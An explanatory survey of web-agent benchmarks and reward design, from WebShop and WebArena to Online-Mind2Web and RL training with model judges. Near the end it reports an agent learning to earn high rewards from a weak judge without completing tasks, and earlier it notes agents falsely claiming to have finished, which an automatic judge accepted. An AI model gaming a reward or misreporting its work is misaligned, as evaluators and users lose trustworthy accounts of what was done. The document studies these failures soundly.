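### WebShop and WebArena: websites built for testing

Other researchers built websites to run on their own computers. WebShop, from 2022, is a simulated online shop with more than a million real products and about 12,000 written requests. An agent has to find and buy a product that meets a given request. WebShop reserves some requests for testing, but agents train and test in the same shop. The best agent bought a product that fully met the request 29% of the time, compared with 59% for human experts.

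*WebShop* also tested its agents on Amazon and eBay and found some transfer, in one of the first tests of a trained agent on live websites. Deng and colleagues object that WebShop's pages are heavily simplified, with an average of only 38 elements. Researchers now often use simulated shops of this kind to train agents, according to the overview of training methods in *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

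WebArena followed in 2023 with working versions of several larger websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a service for sharing code. Researchers run these sites themselves, so they can reset them after every attempt, and a program can check whether the agent changed an order or posted a message. This removes the main obstacles to live testing, which are that sites change, people may object to the traffic, and outcomes may not be recorded.

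The best GPT-4 agent in the original study completed about 14% of WebArena's 812 tasks, while people completed about 78%. WebArena came without a training set, so its websites were new to an agent that relied on a general language model. Yang and colleagues list several agents that other researchers have since trained on similar self-hosted websites. If such an agent is tested on the sites it trained on, its score measures success on new tasks on familiar websites, as Mind2Web's cross-task score does.

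By March 2026, agents had improved greatly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that GPT-5.4 completed 67.3% of tasks on WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena. The revision makes the comparison with the original 14% inexact, and the scoring rules also affect the results. Xue and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which human reviewers judged that an agent based on Claude 3.7 had succeeded at 55.1% of a sample of WebArena tasks, while the automatic rules counted only 30.8%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 42.3% and 25.6%, so the rules evidently rejected many successful attempts.

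The main weakness of copied sites is their small number. Xue and colleagues note that full replicas of modern websites are very difficult to make. An agent that does well on one shop and one forum may still be unable to use an airline's website.

### WebVoyager: live tests become practical

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 643 tasks across 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. One task was to find the price of a two-year protection plan for a PlayStation 4. The paper's own agent, also called WebVoyager, gives GPT-4 with vision a screenshot in which every clickable element has a number. It completed 59.1% of the tasks, while a version that received only a text outline of the page completed 40.1%.

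Pretraining had made this kind of test practical. An agent like DOM-Q-Net had to practice on a page thousands of times before it was useful to test it there. GPT-4 needed no such practice, and with a limit of 15 steps per task, one run through the whole benchmark takes fewer than 10,000 steps.

He and colleagues compromised on the other problems. They left out websites that require a login or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to keep programs out. Only 22.3% of the tasks have a definite answer that they expected to stay the same even in the short term, so people had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. The researchers also had GPT-4 judge the attempts from screenshots, and its verdicts matched the human ones 85.3% of the time.

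WebVoyager has no training set, and nothing in it is strictly held out. Its 15 websites are among the best known in the world, and GPT-4's pretraining data probably included a lot of text from and about them.

### Online-Mind2Web: 136 live websites

By early 2025, OpenAI and the team behind the open-source agent Browser Use had each reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, OpenAI for its Operator agent. Xue and colleagues doubted that live websites had become so easy. They built a simple agent that types a query into Google, opens one of the results and looks for the answer. Without doing anything else on the website, it solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

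The replacement benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Some tasks come from the original Mind2Web, others were rewritten, and the rest are new. Agents must start on the given website and may not use Google. At least two people judged each attempt. On a sample of these tasks, the simple search agent succeeded only 22% of the time.

| Agent | Success on Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|
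| Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

Operator and Browser Use had performed almost equally well on WebVoyager, but Operator succeeded twice as often as Browser Use on the new test. SeeAct, from *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), did as well as several newer agents despite being more than a year old. The drop from WebVoyager has several possible causes, because Xue and colleagues changed the tasks, the websites, the starting point and the judging all at once. WebVoyager's automatic judge had probably inflated some earlier scores, since it tended to accept agents' false claims to have finished.

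Long tasks were still difficult. Claude 3.7 completed 90.4% of the tasks that take a person five steps or fewer, and Operator completed 83.1%. The six agents' average success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points on tasks of 6 to 10 steps and by another 15.4 points on longer ones.

Operator's mistakes also differed from those of the early agents. Almost 58% of its errors involved filtering or sorting, such as setting the wrong price range, and about 20% were navigation errors. It often ignored a number or date in the instruction or got it wrong. Its main difficulty was meeting every condition in the request, although an unfamiliar layout may have contributed to some errors.

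### Live scores in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 92.8% of Online-Mind2Web tasks using screenshots alone. By mid-April, Steel.dev's public list of Online-Mind2Web scores included four systems at 90% or above, led by Browser Use's commercial agent at 97.0%. Small models have also improved. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web, more than Operator had a year earlier, and 74.1% on WebVoyager.

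Exact comparisons between these scores are risky because the judges differ. Steel.dev lists the agent Navigator at 78.7% with human judges and 64.7% with WebJudge, the automatic judge that Xue and colleagues developed. For Claude 4.5, the automatic score is higher, at 59.3% compared with 55.0%. *BrowserForge* (2026) includes Navigator's human-judged 78.7% in a table of WebJudge results, next to 38.0% for its own model. Still, a 14-point difference between judges is much too small to explain the rise from 61.3% to 92.8%.

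The software around a model also affects its score. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 39.0% on Online-Mind2Web when it ran inside the SeeAct agent. *RMSWeb* (2026) cites a 2025 result of 55.4% on the same benchmark for o3 in another agent, which scored 79.3% on WebVoyager.

Even an accurate score on a live site depends partly on when the test was run. Yang and colleagues warn that changes to websites may have made older WebVoyager results hard to compare with new ones. They also describe pop-ups, redirects, blocked access and network failures that can end an attempt through no fault of the agent. Their software is meant to separate these cases from the model's own mistakes.

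A high score on Online-Mind2Web doesn't necessarily mean that an agent can use a website it has never trained on. Developers usually check that the test tasks aren't in the training data, as Yang and colleagues did, but the agent may still have practiced other tasks on the same popular websites. WebGym is stricter because its developers removed every test website from the training set. Mind2Web's older recordings also measure transfer to new websites better, because they separate familiar sites from new ones.

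Tests with more websites produce lower scores. *WebRetriever* (2026) introduces a benchmark with 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites in many industries and languages. On basic navigation, the tested agents succeeded 21.1% of the time on average. With written guidance on how to use each site, the average rose to 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 45.2%.

Agent-E with GPT-4o completed 28.0% of Online-Mind2Web's tasks but only 9% of WebRetriever's end-to-end tasks, according to *WebFovea* (2026). An agent based on the newer Kimi K3 model completed 28% of those end-to-end tasks. WebRetriever's wider choice of websites explains only part of the difference between the benchmarks, because its end-to-end tasks require the agent to return the right information as well as reach the right page. But the low scores suggest that Online-Mind2Web's 136 popular websites are easier than the web as a whole.

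| Test | Websites | What is held out | Best original score | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormWoB (2017) | 4, recorded | Instructions | 16% of human reward | No longer in use |
| WebShop (2022) | 1, simulated | Instructions | 29% | Mainly a training site |
| Mind2Web (2023) | 137, recorded | Tasks, websites or subject areas | 52.0%, 38.9% and 39.6% of steps | Used by OpenAI to measure speed |
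| WebArena (2023) | Several, self-hosted | No training set | About 14% | 67.3% (revised version) |
| WebVoyager (2024) | 15, live | No training set | 59.1% | 74.1% (Yang and colleagues' small model) |
| Online-Mind2Web (2025) | 136, live | No training set | 61.3% | 92.8% |

The newest flagship models are missing from the last column partly because developers have started to report results on other tests. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra includes a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which covers computer use more generally, but none for WebArena or Online-Mind2Web.

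### Did the lack of live tests cause the failures?

The lack of live tests hid failures but didn't directly cause them, because testing an agent doesn't change it. If Liu and colleagues had tried DOMNet on a second airline's live website in 2018, it would probably have failed, since its network and training would have been the same.

Published results had shown some of these failures, though. The 2017 agent scored 16% on recorded airline forms, FLIN's accuracy fell sharply on new websites in 2020, and CoDE's agent did poorly on pages made from scraped parts. None of these experiments needed a live website. The lack of held-out websites was a more important omission than the lack of live ones, and researchers can test on held-out websites using recordings, as Mind2Web later did. FormWoB's four airline websites would have been enough for a first attempt.

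Better tests might have helped indirectly, because researchers keep the designs that score well. QWeb's limit of 100 elements per page did not hurt its performance on its practice form. Deng and colleagues' dataset had pages of more than 1,000 elements, so they included a filter for them in the paper that introduced it. But a harder test, on real airline forms, had existed since 2017, and most researchers kept working with MiniWoB.

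A lack of practice on live websites is a more plausible cause of the early agents' failure to generalize than a lack of tests on them. The same obstacles prevented both, so the agents never got to learn how one company's booking form differs from another's. But access to live websites would not have been enough. When Yang and colleagues trained their model on live sites in 2026, they started from a pretrained model and about 400 demonstrations, and used another model to judge each attempt. A 2018 agent that began with random actions had almost no chance of earning any reward on the copied Alaska form, and would have done no better on the live one.

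## How rewards were defined and what they could teach

An agent can learn by trial and error only where something scores its attempts. Before 2022, that mostly meant pages where researchers could write the scoring rule themselves. They had to decide how much credit to give a half-finished form and whether to penalize extra steps. Partial credit helped raise QWeb's success rate on its training form from 0% to 100%.

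### Four scoring rules

In the MiniWoB tasks that Shi and colleagues released in 2017, each episode has a score between −1 and 1, and a correct result scores lower the longer the agent takes. Suppose the score for a correct result falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 10 seconds. An agent would then earn 0.5 for submitting a correct flight form after 5 seconds, and −1 for submitting a wrong one at any time.

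Some tasks also gave partial credit. Liu and colleagues removed it in their 2018 MiniWoB experiments to make the tasks more consistent, and scored each episode as +1 or −1.

For QWeb, Gur and colleagues kept the +1 and −1, charged 0.1 for each step and tried adding partial credit. They measured progress by comparing the current page with the correct final page. The potential Φ is the share of the final page's elements that the agent has already got right, and each step earns

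partial credit = γ × (Φ after the step − Φ before the step)

For example, a flight form might have three fields, with γ, which discounts later rewards, set to 0.99. Opening the date picker changes no field, so the agent receives only the step penalty of 0.1. Choosing the right date raises Φ from 0 to 1/3 and earns 0.99 × 1/3 = 0.33, or 0.23 after the penalty. The right origin and the right destination each earn another 0.23. Submitting the form earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which brings the total reward for the five steps to 1.49. If the agent replaces the right date with a wrong one, Φ falls and the agent loses the 0.33 it earned for the date.

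In gMiniWoB, Gur and colleagues used a similar rule. The agent receives 1/N for each correct field, where N is the number of fields in the instruction, along with +1 or −1 at the end and a small penalty for each step. It receives no reward for moving to the next page, even when it has to do so to reach the next field.

The table applies these rules to three attempts at the three-field form. The attempts take one, four and five steps, at one second per step. The gMiniWoB figures exclude the per-step penalty.

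| Rule | Submits at once | Submits with two fields right | Submits with all three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB (2017) | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| All or nothing (2018) | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| QWeb without partial credit | −1.1 | −1.4 | 0.5 |
| QWeb with partial credit | −1.1 | −0.74 | 1.49 |
| gMiniWoB (2021) | −1 | −0.33 | 2 |

### Why QWeb gave up without partial credit

Without partial credit, QWeb received a lower reward for getting two fields right than for submitting immediately. Gur and colleagues found that as training went on, QWeb learned to press Submit on its first step. Removing the step penalty, or giving failed episodes no reward instead of −1, didn't help. QWeb either still pressed Submit at once or acted at random until it ran out of steps.

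Partial credit rewards an agent for each correct entry, so a half-right form earns more than giving up. But QWeb still couldn't learn which value belonged in which element without the measure of word overlap.

The idea of rewarding changes in potential comes from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. They proved that such rewards don't change which policy is best, provided the formula discounts only the later potential. QWeb's version discounts both, so the proof doesn't quite apply, but the difference is tiny. Entering a correct date and then erasing it would gain about 0.003 in discounted reward and lose almost 0.2 in step penalties. Partial credit therefore helped QWeb find a routine that worked on the training form, but added no incentive to find one that would also work on other forms.

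### Each rule needs the correct answer

A MiniWoB template already contains the correct answer, QWeb's reward rule needs the complete final page in advance, and gMiniWoB's needs the correct value for every field. Nobody has supplied any of these for a second airline's website. An agent that types WTK into the destination box there doesn't receive a −1, so it can't learn from the mistake and has to rely on its earlier training.

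Gur and colleagues found a way for QWeb to practice without ready-made answers. A simple program fills in a form at random, and a second network, INET, generates an instruction that the completed form would satisfy. The completed form then serves as the correct answer, so QWeb can practice on the instruction with partial credit.

But INET first had to learn which element holds which field, which required a reward from a program that had the correct values. Three-quarters of INET's mistakes came from choosing the wrong element. To write instructions for a new airline's form, INET would have to recognize the form's origin box, which is the same problem the agent needs help with.

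### One attempt in 10^20

Liu and colleagues did give partial credit on the Alaska Airlines form, but only after the agent had filled in every required field and submitted the form. A random agent almost never gets that far. Suppose that 3 of the page's 200 elements would be acceptable at each of 11 steps. The chance of choosing acceptably every time is

(3/200)^11 ≈ 10^-20

This is close to the upper limit that Liu and colleagues give. The real chance is lower because the agent also has to choose what to type. At 1,000 attempts per second, the agent would need about 3 billion years to get its first reward.

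The timing of rewards can matter far more than their amount. If the agent received a reward as soon as it completed each field correctly, and a field took three actions, the chance of a first reward would be (3/200)^3, or about 1 in 300,000. At the same speed, the agent would take five minutes to earn it.

*Glider* (Li and Riva, 2021) describes the same problem on live websites, which had an average of 76 possible actions per page. Li and Riva estimated the chance of completing a three-to-five-step task with random actions at between 10^-10 and 10^-6. They also tried random actions on a four-step task in a medical records system, one of their simplest sites. The first 100 attempts all failed. In a longer run of 500 attempts, which took over two and a half hours, the program succeeded on attempt 358.

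### Failures that the reward can explain

Most of the failures that researchers traced to the reward happened on the training page itself.

| Failure | What fixed it | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| QWeb submits the flight form at once or acts at random | Partial credit, with word overlap: 100% on the same form | Learning the training task |
| A random agent earns nothing on the Alaska form | Exploration guided by one demonstration: average reward 0.97 on the same form | Learning the training task |
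| The cloned DOMNet never completes the task with 5 to 12 checkboxes | Exploration guided by demonstrations: 84% on the same task | Learning the training task |
| DOMNet drops to 64% when the number of boxes differs from training | Nothing tested | Transfer |

A different scoring rule probably wouldn't have fixed the last failure, because the training instructions would still have named at most three boxes.

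As long as the form stays the same, an agent that has memorized positions earns the same reward as one that reads labels, whichever reward rule is used. In gMiniWoB, agents scored by the same rule performed very differently on unseen websites depending on how the generator chose their practice sites, although some of them had never learned the training task properly.

It is still unknown whether partial credit itself improves transfer. Researchers could have trained QWeb to near-perfect scores on one flight form twice, once with partial credit and once with a curriculum of easier versions, then tried both agents on the American Airlines form, but no such comparison from the period seems to exist.

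### Could a reward make transfer worse?

In World of Bits, episodes on recorded websites ended at the first unrecorded request, so an agent earned the most reward by staying on the demonstrators' route. It would have had little practice navigating an unfamiliar site.

Li and Riva tried to freeze their test websites by saving more than 2,000 states of each, but their search still often reached pages they hadn't saved. This suggests how restrictive a recording can be, though it is only indirect evidence of harm. A proper test would be to train one agent on a recording and another on the working site, then compare them on a different website.

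Rewarding speed is another possible problem. A penalty for each step discourages actions that gather information, such as opening a menu to see what it contains. The agent may need those actions on a new form, even though they waste steps on one it knows. The penalty doesn't favor memorized positions over labels, because these networks take in the whole page at once and reading a label takes no extra step.

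Researchers haven't isolated this effect in the early agents, but they have tested limits on episode length, which also push an agent to finish quickly. Yang and colleagues normally trained their 2026 agent with a limit of 15 steps and then 30. With a limit of 10 steps throughout, its success rate fell from 67.0% to 60.7% on Online-Mind2Web and from 64.0% to 57.3% on DeepShop, a test of shopping tasks. A limit of 15 steps throughout lowered the rates by only 2.0 and 0.7 points. In WebGym, shorter training episodes even improved performance on unseen websites. Moderate pressure to finish quickly therefore seems fairly harmless, but a very tight limit hurts performance on longer tasks.

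QWeb compared the agent's final page with a single correct page, so if two flights were equally cheap, only one would count as a success. An agent trained this way might learn preferences that made sense only on its training page, though this too is untested.

### Glider's reward without a correct answer

Li and Riva, at Microsoft Research, designed a reward for live websites that doesn't require the correct final page. Their system, Glider, receives a request with its details marked, such as a fare estimate for a ride from 1st Ave to Central Park, and the address of a website. It then searches the site for a sequence of actions that carries out the request and saves the sequence as a script. The total reward so far is

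R = 5 × task match + 10 × detail matches − 2 × long jumps − 2 × backward moves − steps

The task match compares the words of the request with short texts on the page and with the elements the agent has used. A long jump is a pair of consecutive actions more than half a window apart, and a backward move goes up or to the left. The agent loses points for both because people usually work through a page from left to right and top to bottom. Submitting a form doesn't count as a step.

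A detail match is high when an element contains a value such as "Central Park" and a nearby label contains a related word. Glider divides the label's contribution by 1 + 0.02 × the distance in pixels, so a label 20 pixels away keeps 71% of its weight and one 45 pixels away keeps 53%. DOMNet's spatial embedding, by contrast, ignores labels more than 30 pixels away.

On Lyft's fare page, the reward develops as follows:

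| Action | Task match | Detail matches | Steps | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 2.15 |
| Type the pick-up location | 0.43 | 1.32 | 1 | 14.35 |
| Type the drop-off location | 0.43 | 2.64 | 2 | 26.55 |
| Click "Get estimate" | 0.63 | 2.64 | 2 | 27.55 |

After each action, the agent's reward is the increase in R. The two text entries earn 12.2 points each, while the click that produces the fare estimate earns 1. The reward measures signs of progress, not whether the estimate appeared.

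Li and Riva tested Glider on 164 combinations of tasks and websites, including flight searches, after leaving out sites that blocked it. At least one of its five highest-scoring scripts was correct in 79% of cases, compared with 56% and 60% for two simpler search methods. The top script was correct in only 63% of cases, so in about 15% a wrong script scored higher than a correct one, and a developer had to find the correct script among the other four.

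Glider also compares words mainly by spelling. Words with different first letters count as completely different, so a box labeled "Outbound" gets no credit for matching "departure". Li and Riva tried models that compare meanings, but these confused the agent.

Glider learns from scratch for every request and website instead of transferring a skill, and 100 practice episodes of about 18 seconds each take half an hour. Still, it shows that by 2021 researchers could get a usable, if unreliable, reward from a live website. A natural next experiment would have been to train one general agent with such a reward on many airlines' sites.

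### Rules and judges in recent RL

Recent systems get their rewards in two main ways. In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on WebArena's self-hosted websites, where a written rule for each task checks the final state for signs of success, such as a confirmation message. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't. As with MiniWoB, somebody had to know the correct result beforehand.

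Yang and colleagues trained OpenWebRL on live websites, where no such rules exist. They had another model, GPT-4.1, judge each attempt from the instruction, the agent's answer, its actions and recent screenshots. An attempt earned a positive reward only if the judge accepted it and the agent wrote its actions in the required format.

Both teams began with a pretrained model, had it imitate successful episodes, and then used RL. The table gives success rates on 165 WebArena tasks for the first two models and averages over three live tests for the others.

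| Model | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, written rules | 6.1% | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, written rules | 8.5% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, judge | 39.3% | 52.0% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, judge | 48.0% | 56.7% | 68.7% |

RL added 12 to 24 points using rewards that gave no partial credit for individual fields. But WebAgent-R1 was trained and tested on the same five websites, and OpenWebRL may also have been trained on some of its test sites. WebGym's gain of almost 17 points on held-out websites is better evidence that RL can help on new sites.

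Sparse reward is still a problem for these models. Both teams have the agent attempt a task several times and compare each attempt's reward R with the rest of the group:

advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. An agent that succeeds 6.1% of the time on every task would have at least one success in about 40% of such groups, compared with 83% for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time.

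This helps explain why imitation mattered. When Wei and colleagues skipped it, the 3-billion-parameter model got slightly worse during RL. It often left out part of an action and rarely earned a reward. In OpenWebRL, RL without imitation added only 2.3 points on the hardest Online-Mind2Web tasks, compared with 22.3 points after imitation.

However, Yang and colleagues got a weaker final agent when they started with 1,900 demonstrations instead of about 400. They suspect that the heavier imitation left the model less able to change during RL, but the larger set was also less carefully selected.

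Pretraining had already given Qwen3-VL-4B most of what the early agents lacked. Before RL training, it could read a screenshot, understand a request in ordinary English and complete 39.3% of the live tasks. RL training then used about 54,000 attempts, each with a single reward. Those rewards contain at most about 11 kilobytes of information, which is enough to make existing skills more reliable but far too little to teach a network English.

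OpenWebRL also relied on pretraining for its reward, which came from a pretrained model acting as judge. This judge doesn't require a correct answer written in advance, so an agent can keep learning on websites that nobody has prepared for it. Judging fees are about $545 per training run. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller judge to copy GPT-4.1's verdicts, which it matched 89.8% of the time. The agent trained with this smaller judge averaged 68.3%, almost the same as with the original judge.

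An agent can also learn to get high rewards from a judge without completing the tasks. Yang and colleagues saw this when their judge was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model without that extra training. The agent's reward during training was higher than with GPT-4.1 as the judge, but its success rate in testing was much lower.
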